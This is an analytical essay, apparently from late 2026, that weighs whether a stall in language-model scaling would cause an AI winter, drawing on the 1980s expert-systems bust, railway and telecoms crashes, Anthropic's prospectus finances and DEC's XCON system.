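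Senator sees another parallel in specialised hardware, but with a difference. Small companies built Lisp machines in small numbers and sold them mostly to research laboratories. Some of the world's richest corporations now build AI chips, which are part of ordinary computing infrastructure. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, compared with about $1 billion in 1985. Senator also counted paper titles in the proceedings of AAAI's annual conference. Large language models appeared in one title in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025, while expert systems appeared in eight in 1980. The conference is far bigger now, so these counts exaggerate the contrast, but the rise from two to 264 in two years still shows how quickly researchers took up the subject.

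A larger boom could be a safer one, or it could have further to fall. Senator doesn't settle which.

#### Senator's three endings

He proposes that a boom can end in one of three ways. In **disillusionment**, inflated expectations are not met, so research funding dries up, industry stops investing, companies shut down pilot projects, and researchers rename their work. In **realism**, the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and can't do, and they keep using it as a component of larger systems. In **explosion**, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world.

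He classes expert systems as a disillusionment and the internet as an explosion, "with growing pains after the hype of the late 1990s". These labels fit less well when the four measures are considered separately. The internet's growing pains included the dot-com bust, so it was an explosion when measured by use but close to a disillusionment when measured by share price.

Senator's own figures show that expert systems don't fit one label either. From 1989 AAAI held a separate conference for AI applications, which at first accepted only systems already in service. In 1991, four years after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, eight of that conference's 21 papers had "expert" in the title, and in 1996 four of 18 still did. Over the same years expert systems disappeared from the titles at AAAI's main research conference, while database companies such as Oracle added rule-processing to their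 products. Users carried on with expert systems after researchers had lost interest, which looks like disillusionment in research and realism in use.

Senator doesn't think another winter is the most likely outcome. He considers the possibility that scaling succeeds and produces AGI, and a darker one in which competing companies release systems they don't understand, a disaster causes deaths or large financial losses, and governments respond with heavy regulation while funding dries up. That winter could come without a stall. But he thinks "and hope[s]" that a slow deflation is far more likely, after which language models are one tool among many and new ideas take over research. So although his paper documents the parallels with the 1980s most fully, its view is closer to Fenollosa's. His forecast is weaker because it is also a hope, and he gives no argument for why this boom should deflate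 slowly when the expert-systems boom did not.

#### Marcus on the money

Gary Marcus has been predicting financial trouble for generative AI since August 2023. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 13 November 2026) restates his argument. He argues that all the developers use similar techniques and training data, so none of them can keep a lead and they must compete on price. Training is very expensive (the Claude 5.5 models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop), and so is running the models. That leaves little room for profit, and he thinks the models are still too unreliable for customers to pay much more. He adds that even if the models are improving, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested.

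As new evidence, Marcus cited six-month falls in share prices of 29 per cent for Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, 35 per cent for Oracle and 54 per cent for CoreWeave. Nvidia had also been helping to finance the industry by investing in its own customers, and after a change of chief executive, Marcus expected it to stop. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, he wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped and doubted that Anthropic could easily sell its shares to the public that week.

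虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, in what the site calls the largest share offering in history. The listing is evidence against the view that the boom was already over, though one success doesn't prove that investors will keep paying. Marcus admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected.

Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026) attributes the November falls in AI stocks to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on top of worries about funding and about tighter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) also links Nvidia's fall on 12 November to the resignation. Frontier models were still improving at the time, so a stall did not cause the falls. If scaling did stall in 2027,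 it would be hard to tell how much of any further fall in investment the stall had caused and how much would have happened anyway.

Marcus gives good reasons to think AI companies could run out of money, but much weaker reasons to expect a winter. He doesn't mention the earlier winters in either post. In another, *Let’s be honest, Generative AI isn’t going all that well*, he attacks the technology, calling it "shoddy" and doubting that more scaling will fix its faults. But a price war can ruin developers while their customers go on using cheap models, which would look more like what happened to railways.

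### An infrastructure bust

An index of British railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845, according to Advance, and railway investment reached about 7 per cent of national income at its peak. The lines then cost more and earned less than promoters had forecast, and credit tightened. By the end of the decade the index had fallen about 65 per cent from its peak. The surviving companies bought the failed ones for very little, according to Hackaday's *Railway Mania As A Cautionary Tale* (2026), and the trains kept running. The crash was no reason to predict in 1847 that Britain would not need railways in the 1850s.

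Much the same happened in the United States a generation later. American railroads borrowed heavily to build new lines, until there were more railroad bonds for sale than investors wanted. Many of the companies went bankrupt and brought down one of the biggest banks in New York, which set off the panic of 1873, as EconoFact describes. Writing in Fortune (2026), the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed puts projected spending on AI infrastructure at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2 to 3 per cent of GDP, and says that spending on this scale has ended badly before. As a share of GDP, the AI boom is less than half the size of Britain's railway mania, which is a reason to expect less damage to the rest of the economy, though shareholders could still lose heavily.

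*What History Tells Us About The AI Investment Boom* (Swedroe) summarises a general argument from Edward Chancellor, a historian of speculative manias. High returns in a new industry attract capital and competitors. Everybody builds at once, so supply outgrows demand, prices fall, and companies fail. The infrastructure remains, and new users benefit because they get it cheaply. The argument assumes only that competing investors build faster than customers' spending grows and that a technology can be worth much more to its users than its builders manage to charge for it, so it can hold even if the technology does not disappoint. *What history can teach us about AI frenzy* (Krugman, 2025) describes an earlier technology boom whose enthusiasts were right about the technology but whose investors still lost most of their money.

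The economist Carlota Perez treats the crash as part of how a technology spreads. In her scheme, which Daily Maverick applies to AI, speculators first invest in infrastructure faster than the economy can absorb it. This installation phase ends in a mania and a bust. In the deployment phase that follows, businesses put the infrastructure to productive use. On this view, the most important growth in AI use would come after investors had lost their money.

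The railway and telecoms busts did not depend on a stall in the technology, which makes them a weaker comparison for a stall in language-model scaling. Locomotives kept improving after 1847. Engineers kept finding ways to send more data down a fibre after 2000, which if anything worsened the glut of fibre. These busts show what happens when investment outruns revenue. They are less informative about a technology that has itself stopped improving, for which expert systems are a closer comparison.

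Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks a stall is unlikely. But he told the Guardian, in an interview that Landymore quotes, that there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" and that this could cause a real financial crash, because many of the people putting trillions into AI expect it to keep advancing at about the present pace. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital went further, writing that nothing short of AGI would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. If they are right, a stall would cause a bust by removing the expectation on which investors had based their prices.

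#### Who loses, and for how long

The telecoms bust after 2000 is the closest precedent for the way AI companies are financed. In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, the British politician Chi Onwurah (2026) recalls working as an engineer for a company that made equipment to increase the capacity of fast internet connections. Suppliers lent customers the money to buy their products. When the money ran out, her employer went under, WorldCom and Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy, and the equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lost about 99 per cent of their stock-market value. She sees the same pattern in AI, where Anthropic buys computing capacity, powered by Nvidia's chips, from a company in which Nvidia is a major investor.

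Circular finance of this kind makes some ordinary tests of a bubble misleading. Khaleej Times reports that after the November falls, Nvidia's shares cost about 12 times its expected earnings for the next year, the lowest ratio since 2012. In 2000, shares in Cisco, which sold the equipment that ran the early internet, cost more than a hundred times its earnings. Nvidia looks cheap on that measure, but Daily Maverick points out that chipmakers' earnings are other companies' capital expenditure. Nvidia's earnings would therefore fall if those companies stopped building data centres.

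Haigh uses Cisco to show how long the losses can last. Cisco was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By 2024 its sales and profits were higher than in 2000, but it was no longer among the fifty most valuable. He also notes that others can gain, as J.P. Morgan did in the 1880s when he built his fortune by buying and merging struggling American railroads after European investors had paid for too many of them.

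The wider economy could make the aftermath of a stall worse. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman thinks that if an AI bubble burst, it would almost surely cause a recession, probably a deeper one than followed the dot-com boom, and that unemployment would stay high for years even if the recession were short. The economist Servaas Storm expects the data-centre bubble to be costly for society as well as for investors. A recession would reduce what customers spend on AI, regardless of how good it is.

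Even if the technology survives, the decline could be long. The Nasdaq didn't regain its March 2000 peak until 2015, though the number of people using the internet never fell in that time. Those fifteen years are longer than the whole slide in AI conference attendance, from 1986 to 1999.

#### Gildea's 200 booms

It is easy to pick individual railway stories to suit an argument. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that the analyst William Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout, including British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak.

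The 58 per cent is the median fall among the busts alone, so it leaves out the roughly 50 booms that ended well. If all of those had smaller falls than any of the busts, the median for the full 200 would be the fall in a bust ranked a third of the way up from the mildest, which can't be more than 58 per cent and is probably a good deal less. The study therefore implies a three-in-four chance of a bust and, if there is one, an even chance that investors lose at least 58 per cent, rather than a 58 per cent loss in a typical buildout boom.

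The three-in-four figure is hard to judge because Warren and Gildea's article doesn't say how large a rise counts as a boom or how large a fall counts as a bust. Hindsight may also have inflated the share of busts, since people remember a wave of building as a boom partly because it crashed, and remember steady building that paid for itself as growth. The cases aren't independent either. A single crash, like that of 2000, can bring down several technologies together, so two hundred booms may provide much less evidence than two hundred independent cases would. Gildea published the full study in a newsletter for professionals who follow the AI economy, and a replication by someone else would be welcome.

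The study also measures share prices, which are only part of one of the four measures. Share prices leave out much of what happened in the two examples. After the bicycle bust, bicycles got cheaper and far more people rode them. American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about thirty years after the 1970s, but they kept running most of those they had built. A technology can therefore stay in use after a bust while its builders have hardly any work for three decades. For AI, that would be a winter in investment and perhaps in research, but not in use.

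Warren and Gildea find that AI has two traits in common with past busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it borrowed, is paying for the buildout. But in past busts, companies built ahead of paying customers, whereas by Warren and Gildea's estimate AI infrastructure now earns 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. To cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent a year, or 2.7-fold over the two years. That growth rate is the figure to watch in a stall, because it is easier to imagine while each new model can do work that the last one couldn't.

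### Where the predictions differ

None of the people above forecasts all four measures, so the table extends their arguments and takes rough magnitudes from the precedents they rely on.

| Measure | AI autumn | Another winter | Infrastructure bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability growth** | Slower, but continues through smaller and more efficient models | Stays low until researchers find a different technique | Slows while money for large training runs is short; picks up when computing power gets cheap |
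| **Investment** | Falls modestly and recovers in a few years, though valuations may drop further | Falls by well over half; stays down for ten years or more | Share prices fall by more than half and new building drops sharply; the old peak may take ten years or more to return |
| **Research activity** | Hardly falls; moves towards efficiency | Falls for years, as grants and openings for students shrink | Failing companies cut staff; survivors hire some of them |
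| **Use** | Keeps growing | Companies end many projects; the rest continue inside other software, often under another name | Keeps growing after a pause, at lower prices and through fewer companies |

Of these outcomes, only an AI autumn would see investment recover quickly. Another winter and an infrastructure bust would both bring a deep, long fall in investment, so the way to tell them apart is by how much people use AI. If investment halved but use kept growing every year, the railway comparison would have been right. If use also shrank, or stopped growing for years, the comparison with the 1980s would look much better.

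These views differ because of several disagreements about fact, including whether AI companies have built capacity before there is demand for it. Daily Maverick says the companies are borrowing record sums to meet demand that doesn't exist, while Warren and Gildea say the data centres in service earn more than they cost. Part of this conflict is about timing, since existing capacity can be profitable while the capacity on order has no customers yet.

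Evans and Cahn also disagree about what investors think they are buying. Cahn thinks they are paying for AGI, while Evans thinks they are paying for better advertising and software, in which case a stall would disappoint them only a little.

It isn't clear whether a stall would raise or lower developers' profits. A developer that saw no point in a larger training run could skip it and cut one of its biggest costs while keeping its revenue. But its rivals would catch up with a model that had stopped improving, and the price war that Marcus describes would then eliminate the savings.

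Fenollosa and the railway historians both count on the assets outlasting their owners. Hackaday thinks the railway comparison fails here, because British trains still use main lines the Victorians built, while AI chips lose most of their value within years. Anyone who bought the chips cheaply after a bust would soon have to start replacing them. Trained models don't wear out, but they do go out of date.

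Fenollosa's fourth premise, that researchers can make progress cheaply, is also a factual claim, and the history of scaling is evidence against it. Most of the recent gains came with large increases in computing power. Efficiency research might have done nearly as well with a fraction of the money, but researchers have not had to test this.

Government funding is also uncertain, since rivalry between governments in the 1980s didn't prevent the winter. An optimist has to believe that rivalry between the United States and China would lead governments to maintain or increase their funding when private investors leave.

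The last disagreement is about how widely AI was used in the twentieth century. Haigh's table describes it as "rarely applied outside lab", while Senator lists some of the largest companies in America as users in the 1980s. Both could be true if those companies had a few hundred working systems between them and most of their staff never used one. In that case, AI had too few customers in the 1980s to support an industry, and the argument that customers didn't save AI last time is much weaker.

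## Whether product revenue would carry the field through

In the mid-1980s, companies around the world were spending about $1 billion a year on AI, and a winter still followed. In the third quarter of 2026, a single developer, Anthropic, took in $17 billion. Such revenue would help in a stall if it still covered developers' bills after growth stopped. Funding for research would depend on how much was left.

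### The billion dollars of 1985

Most of the 1980s figure was what companies spent on in-house departments that wrote expert systems for their own use. The rest was revenue for firms that sold AI products. A billion dollars in 1985 is worth roughly $3 billion today, which Anthropic now takes in about every sixteen days. That comparison understates the change, because an equivalent modern total would also include the wages of everyone building AI tools inside banks, factories and software companies.

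Customers also paid differently in the 1980s. A company that bought a Lisp machine could use it for years while paying the manufacturer little beyond maintenance, so manufacturers depended on new orders. When customers stopped starting projects, sales collapsed even where the old programs kept running, as they did at DEC. Developers of language models mostly charge by use. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they consume, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. This income continues as long as people use the models, but it can disappear quickly because many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

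Bankruptcy dates give only a rough idea of how fast vendors' sales fell after 1987. Symbolics, a maker of Lisp machines, lasted about six years after its market collapsed. It filed for bankruptcy in 1993, and in 1995 a finance company bought its assets for about $535,000, leaving nothing for shareholders, according to 虎嗅网. The same outlet reports that attendance at AAAI's annual conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, a drop of 74 per cent. These figures show how deep the decline was, which Haigh's columns do not, but they cover only one conference and come from one database.

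### From one agency to many investors

In the early 1970s ARPA could end a laboratory's research programme by itself, and it remained the main American funder through the boom of the 1980s. Today private investors supply far more money than any government agency. Worldwide private investment in AI reached $344.7 billion in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in an article by 虎嗅网. The article also describes a database from Beating, which counts $294 billion raised by developers of frontier models alone in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with $1.1 billion in all of 2022.

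No official can now cut off funding for the whole field. But investors react to the same interest rates and news, so they tend to pull out at the same time. Private investment in AI fell by 28 per cent between 2021 and 2023, when rates rose and technology shares dropped. Investors also pay in shorter instalments. The median time between a company's funding rounds was 13 months before 2025 and has been under eight since. Some companies raise money early because investors are keen. But unless its customers were paying it enough, a start-up that had planned its spending around a new round every eight months would be in trouble sooner than a university laboratory with a three-year grant.

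### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic is the much better documented of the two, because a company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. American rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not part-year figures.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives an unaudited figure of $17.0 billion for the third quarter. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that growth slowed in that quarter and the company returned to an operating loss. Revenue had risen by 144 per cent in the second quarter and rose by 47 per cent in the third, a rate that would still more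 than quadruple it in a year. Walter, Kurschat and Stephan's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic had to buy at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

OpenAI has published no prospectus. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) relays an October Reuters report in which an unnamed source said OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. In September, Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had already put the figure near $70 billion. Because that matches the year-end forecast, the Axios report may have presented a forecast as current revenue, so $50 billion is the safer figure to use.

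| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Not given here | Annual accounts, subject to audit |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Loss of $0.69 billion | Company's prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion | Company's prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $50 billion a year (run rate) | Unknown | One unnamed source |

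Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion. Many headlines gave the loss as $104 billion, which is accurate but nearly useless for judging how the business performed. Early backers lent the company money that later turns into shares. Those promised shares became more valuable as the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss. Boran, in *Anthropic’s guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much*, attributes $94.3 billion of the total to this item.

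A more serious doubt is whether Anthropic's customers could keep paying in a bust. Five customers supplied about a quarter of the nine months' revenue, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, and Anthropic has not named them. If some are start-ups that pay with investors' money, Anthropic would lose part of this revenue when the investors stopped funding them. Makers of Lisp machines had a similar weakness, since they sold mostly to research laboratories.

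Most of the growth has come from existing customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers that spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier was spending about $900 by September. After a stall, customers would have less reason to increase their spending so quickly, although many would still be finding uses for the models they already had.

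### Costs now and costs to come

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that $2.4 billion of that went to serving paying customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and internal use. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and the fees it pays to partners that resell its models. A year earlier, these figures were 12 cents and 2 cents.

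The 66 cents came to nearly $11 billion over the half-year. Everything else, mainly research and administration, cost about $11.4 billion. Customers were therefore paying for around 94 per cent of Anthropic's research and overheads, on top of the products themselves. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but that is more than the whole computing bill. It is probably the entire research budget, salaries included.)

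So revenue is paying for research as well as products, at least at one company and for now. The difficulty is that by 10 November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030. The $900.9 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under agreements with no fixed amount. Investors did not get these figures at first, because Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in its first confidential filing, five confidential amendments and the first public version, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

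Customers have promised Anthropic far less. According to Kahn, the company held contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales at the end of June, or just over one cent for every dollar it now owes. It has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

Anthropic's suppliers have debts too, because data-centre companies borrow to build once Anthropic has signed a contract. Anthropic signs because it expects its customers to spend more every year. JPMorgan expects about $900 billion of AI spending worldwide in 2026. 虎嗅网 puts AI-related bond issues at more than $680 billion, while Világgazdaság gave $500 billion. 虎嗅网 also puts the capital expenditure of the four largest technology companies at 2.44 per cent of American GDP. A good part of this lending depends on customers who can leave whenever they like, though lenders may think of it as lending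 to large, safe companies.

### A developer that stops training

Suppose that Anthropic had stopped training frontier models on 1 October 2026 and simply gone on selling the ones it had. A rough budget for the following twelve months, using cost shares from the first half of 2026, would look like this:

1. If sales stay at their third-quarter level, revenue is 4 × 17 = $68 billion.
2. Partner fees and marketing take 19 cents of each dollar, or $13 billion.
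3. Salaries, administration and other costs apart from computing were running at up to $11 billion a year. With no new models to build, assume the company keeps half of this, or about $6 billion.
4. Computing for customers takes 15 cents of each dollar, or $10 billion.

That leaves $39 billion (68 − 13 − 6 − 10). A developer that stopped competing to build better models would be very profitable if it could pay for only the computing it needed.

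Product revenue can't carry the field through. Anthropic has already signed contracts that commit it to $71 billion for the year, and most of them require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. That capacity would easily cover its customers' needs, so the $71 billion replaces the $10 billion in step 4. The result is a loss of $22 billion (68 − 13 − 6 − 71).

The table adds two cases. In one, the year's revenue is 64 per cent higher, which is the yearly growth that Warren and Gildea think the industry needs. In the other, customers use the models as much as before, but competition has cut prices by 40 per cent.

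| $ billion, year to September 2027 | Revenue up 64% | No growth | No growth, prices down 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 112 | 68 | 41 |
| Partner fees and marketing | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| Staff and other costs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Computing under contract | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| **Left over** | **14** | **−22** | **−44** |
| Left over if it paid only for computing it used | 68 | 39 | 17 |

The last row is positive in every column, even after a large price cut, so selling access to a finished model is a good business. But Anthropic would lose money because it had bought enough computing power for a company several times its size.

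A price cut hurts so much because it reduces revenue without reducing the number of words the model has to produce. It might increase use, as OpenAI told investors its own recent cuts had done, according to The Paypers. A two-thirds rise in use would make up for a 40 per cent cut. Serving the extra customers would cost almost nothing, since the company would be paying for the idle chips anyway. But every developer with idle chips would have the same reason to cut prices, and they couldn't all gain customers from one another. Railways got into price wars for a similar reason, since a line costs nearly as much to own when the trains are empty.

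Prices have already been falling. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that the company preserved its margins. It could do both because the new model was more efficient. Developers that cut prices after a stall would have to save money through better software and chips, or accept lower margins.

#### How long the money would last

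None of these losses would close Anthropic within a year. It had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Walter and colleagues. The November share sale raised about $105 billion more before fees, excluding what the founders received for their own shares. The two amounts total about $235 billion.

Later years would be harder. Subtracting the $71 billion from the $452 billion due by the end of 2030 leaves $381 billion to pay over three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, the yearly loss would rise to $68 billion and the cash would run out in late 2030, or about a year earlier if prices were 40 per cent lower. To break even over those years, Anthropic would need revenue of about $152 billion a year, a little over twice its annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. It might reach that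 level before any stall began. If the stall came in 2029 rather than 2027, the company would be much larger, though its commitments would probably be larger too.

This calculation leaves out tax, interest and the payments that have no fixed amount. It may also overstate the losses, because Anthropic can cancel one of its largest contracts. It rents chips from SpaceXAI for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If the committed total counts that contract in full, cancelling it would save around $10 billion in the first year and up to $37 billion a year after that, more than half of the later losses in the no-growth case. The agreements with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, worth about $430 billion at a minimum, can be cancelled only if one side defaults. Anthropic could try to rent out its spare capacity, but in a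 general stall other developers would be doing the same.

The example also assumes that every developer stalls. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). If only Anthropic stalled, customers would gradually move to rivals' better models, and its revenue would fall well below the no-growth case. In an industry-wide stall, customers would have less reason to switch, except to save money.

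#### What would be left for research

In all three columns of the table, revenue is enough to keep the products running. At first, customers would hardly notice if a company skipped a frontier training run. Research is funded from the money left over, and suppliers have a legal claim on that money first. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered nearly all of its research because its supplier contracts were still small. By 2028, the same revenue would cover none of it.

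A developer that had contracted for more chips than it needed could let its researchers use the spare ones at almost no extra cost. A stalled company might therefore have more computing power for experiments than it has now, as long as it could pay its suppliers, and its research would depend on how many researchers it still employed. An expert-systems vendor whose sales slumped in 1988 had no comparable surplus to give its staff.

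The research would be narrow, however. A company in that position would look for cheaper ways to serve its models and for features it could charge for. A new approach that might take ten years to earn anything is harder to justify to shareholders who are already losing money. After the 1980s, such work depended on grants.

### The rest of the industry

Anthropic's position resembles that of the whole industry. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue is 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service, so it could fall by 30 per cent and still cover that cost. That is a comfortable margin, wider than railway promoters had in the 1840s or telecoms companies had in 2000.

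If revenue has to grow by 64 per cent a year for two years to cover the data centres on order, then with no growth it would cover only about 37 per cent of their cost. If it grew at half the required rate, 32 per cent a year, it would cover 65 per cent. Warren and Gildea add that companies can still cut orders for chips that manufacturers have not yet delivered. This would reduce the companies' shortfall by passing some of it to the chipmakers.

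Some of those chipmakers are also funding the boom. When Anthropic listed, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of its shares in a separate private sale. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing power. Suppose Nvidia buys a billion dollars of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic spends the money renting data centres full of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's sales go up, but its own money is funding the increase. Google and Amazon are even more entangled, since both have invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it.

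The $26 billion is more than a third of what Anthropic owes its suppliers over the next year, but much less than its customers pay in a year. Anthropic also never has to repay the money, because its suppliers bought shares, whereas telecoms suppliers had made loans.

A supplier that owns part of a struggling customer has good reason to renegotiate its contracts, because otherwise it could lose both its investment and its sales. This makes a sudden default less likely but spreads the damage more widely. If a supplier renegotiated with Anthropic, Anthropic would survive and the supplier's profits would fall. Investment in new data centres would drop sharply, but people would keep using the models much as before.

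### The falls of autumn 2026

Part of this scenario happened in the stock market in the last months of 2026. Nvidia's shares closed at a record $239.24 on 6 October (International Business Times, *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025*, 2026). *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by 20 November the shares had fallen 47.5 per cent and the company had lost more than $2.5 trillion in value. 虎嗅网's figure of a 46 per cent fall in seven weeks is about right for the low point.

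Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November and regained nearly $1 trillion of its lost value in a day. Much of that gain was gone two days later, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. By 1 December the shares were about 34 per cent below their record, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). They fell another 3 per cent the next day, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends mixed; Nvidia weighs on Nasdaq*.

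Bomey cites a reported investigation of Nvidia's accounts and the threat of stricter export controls as causes, along with Huang's resignation and worries about funding and the midterm elections. Traders also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. Nvidia's business, however, was doing well. It reported strong demand in the week of the low and raised its revenue forecast for 2027.

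Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. In early October prospective buyers thought it was worth as much as $2 trillion, but a month later some were talking of $1.1 trillion. The company listed on 19 November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that it sold its shares at $83, above the range it had first proposed, for a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.91 on the second, dipped below $83 the following week and reached $110.76 on 1 December.

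Not all of that demand reflected confidence in AI. The suppliers, who had their own reasons to keep Anthropic spending, provided $26 billion of the $107 billion raised, almost a quarter. Index funds also buy shares whatever their managers think of AI, and the research firm Intropic, cited by Khaleej Times, estimates that they will buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

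Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, filed for bankruptcy in October. Google had paid about $2.7 billion two years earlier to license its technology and hire its founder. 虎嗅网 presents the bankruptcy as a sign of a general decline in AI, but the company blamed legal and operational trouble, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Families had sued it over suicides and self-harm among teenagers who used the service. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence of such a decline, but it does show that a popular product does not always support a company.

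So far the fall in share prices has had little visible effect elsewhere. Nvidia's customers had reportedly cancelled no orders by 5 November, but that was two weeks before the low. On 1 December Amazon was trying to raise $13 billion by selling notes that convert into shares, and the data-centre company Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease involving a developer of frontier models, so companies could evidently still borrow and build. There is also no sign that people used AI less. Customers wanted more from Anthropic in the third quarter than it had the computing power to supply, but its fourth-quarter figures, the first to cover the fall, are not out yet.

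Less is known about research and hiring. Anthropic released a new model on 9 November and said it delayed the next one for safety reasons. The market reports mention no cuts to research budgets or staff, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the reports are about share prices. A fall in share prices could reduce researchers' pay, since AI companies pay many of them partly in stock. Any other effect would probably take more than eight weeks to appear, because most companies set their hiring and research budgets once a year, and many were still drafting their 2027 budgets when Nvidia's shares reached their low.

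## Whether deployed and open-weight models would keep their value

A language model can keep working after its developer runs out of money. For this reason, Fenollosa predicts an autumn instead of a winter. He thinks today's models could stay useful for decades without further improvement. The 1980s provide a test of this idea, because some expert systems also worked, yet companies abandoned most of the early ones.

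### XCON

The most famous was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check orders for its VAX computers. Customers chose from 420 components, and a typical order contained about 90. Many orders lacked essential parts or combined incompatible ones. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at DEC, technical editors corrected these orders by hand, which delayed production, and many attempts to automate the job had failed.

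John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, who imagined the AI winter) began work on the problem in December 1978. Within about four months he had a program that used fewer than 200 rules about VAX computers and could handle only the simplest orders. Over the next four months DEC's experts pointed out its mistakes. Each time, he corrected the rule responsible or split it in two, and he ended up with nearly three times as many rules.

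Each XCON rule consisted of conditions and an action. One rule connected a disk drive with two ports to two controllers if the drive had no controller yet and two suitable ones were idle. XCON repeatedly looked for rules whose conditions were true and applied one, until the order was complete. *R1* (McDermott, 1980), which uses the program's research name, describes a version with 772 rules, 480 for configuration and the rest more general. In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott fixed these, the program configured the orders correctly.

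DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's history of the boom in Communications of the ACM. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of course notes from Middlesex University, gives $25 million a year for XCON and says the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. Both savings figures could be right, since the higher one covers two systems, but neither source shows how the savings were calculated.

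### What it cost to keep XCON working

Carnegie Mellon delivered the program in 1980, and DEC soon found that it needed ongoing maintenance. Most of the engineers who took it over were not AI specialists, and none of them knew the language McDermott had written it in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, before they could maintain it themselves. DEC later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system nobody updates "will quickly become obsolete".

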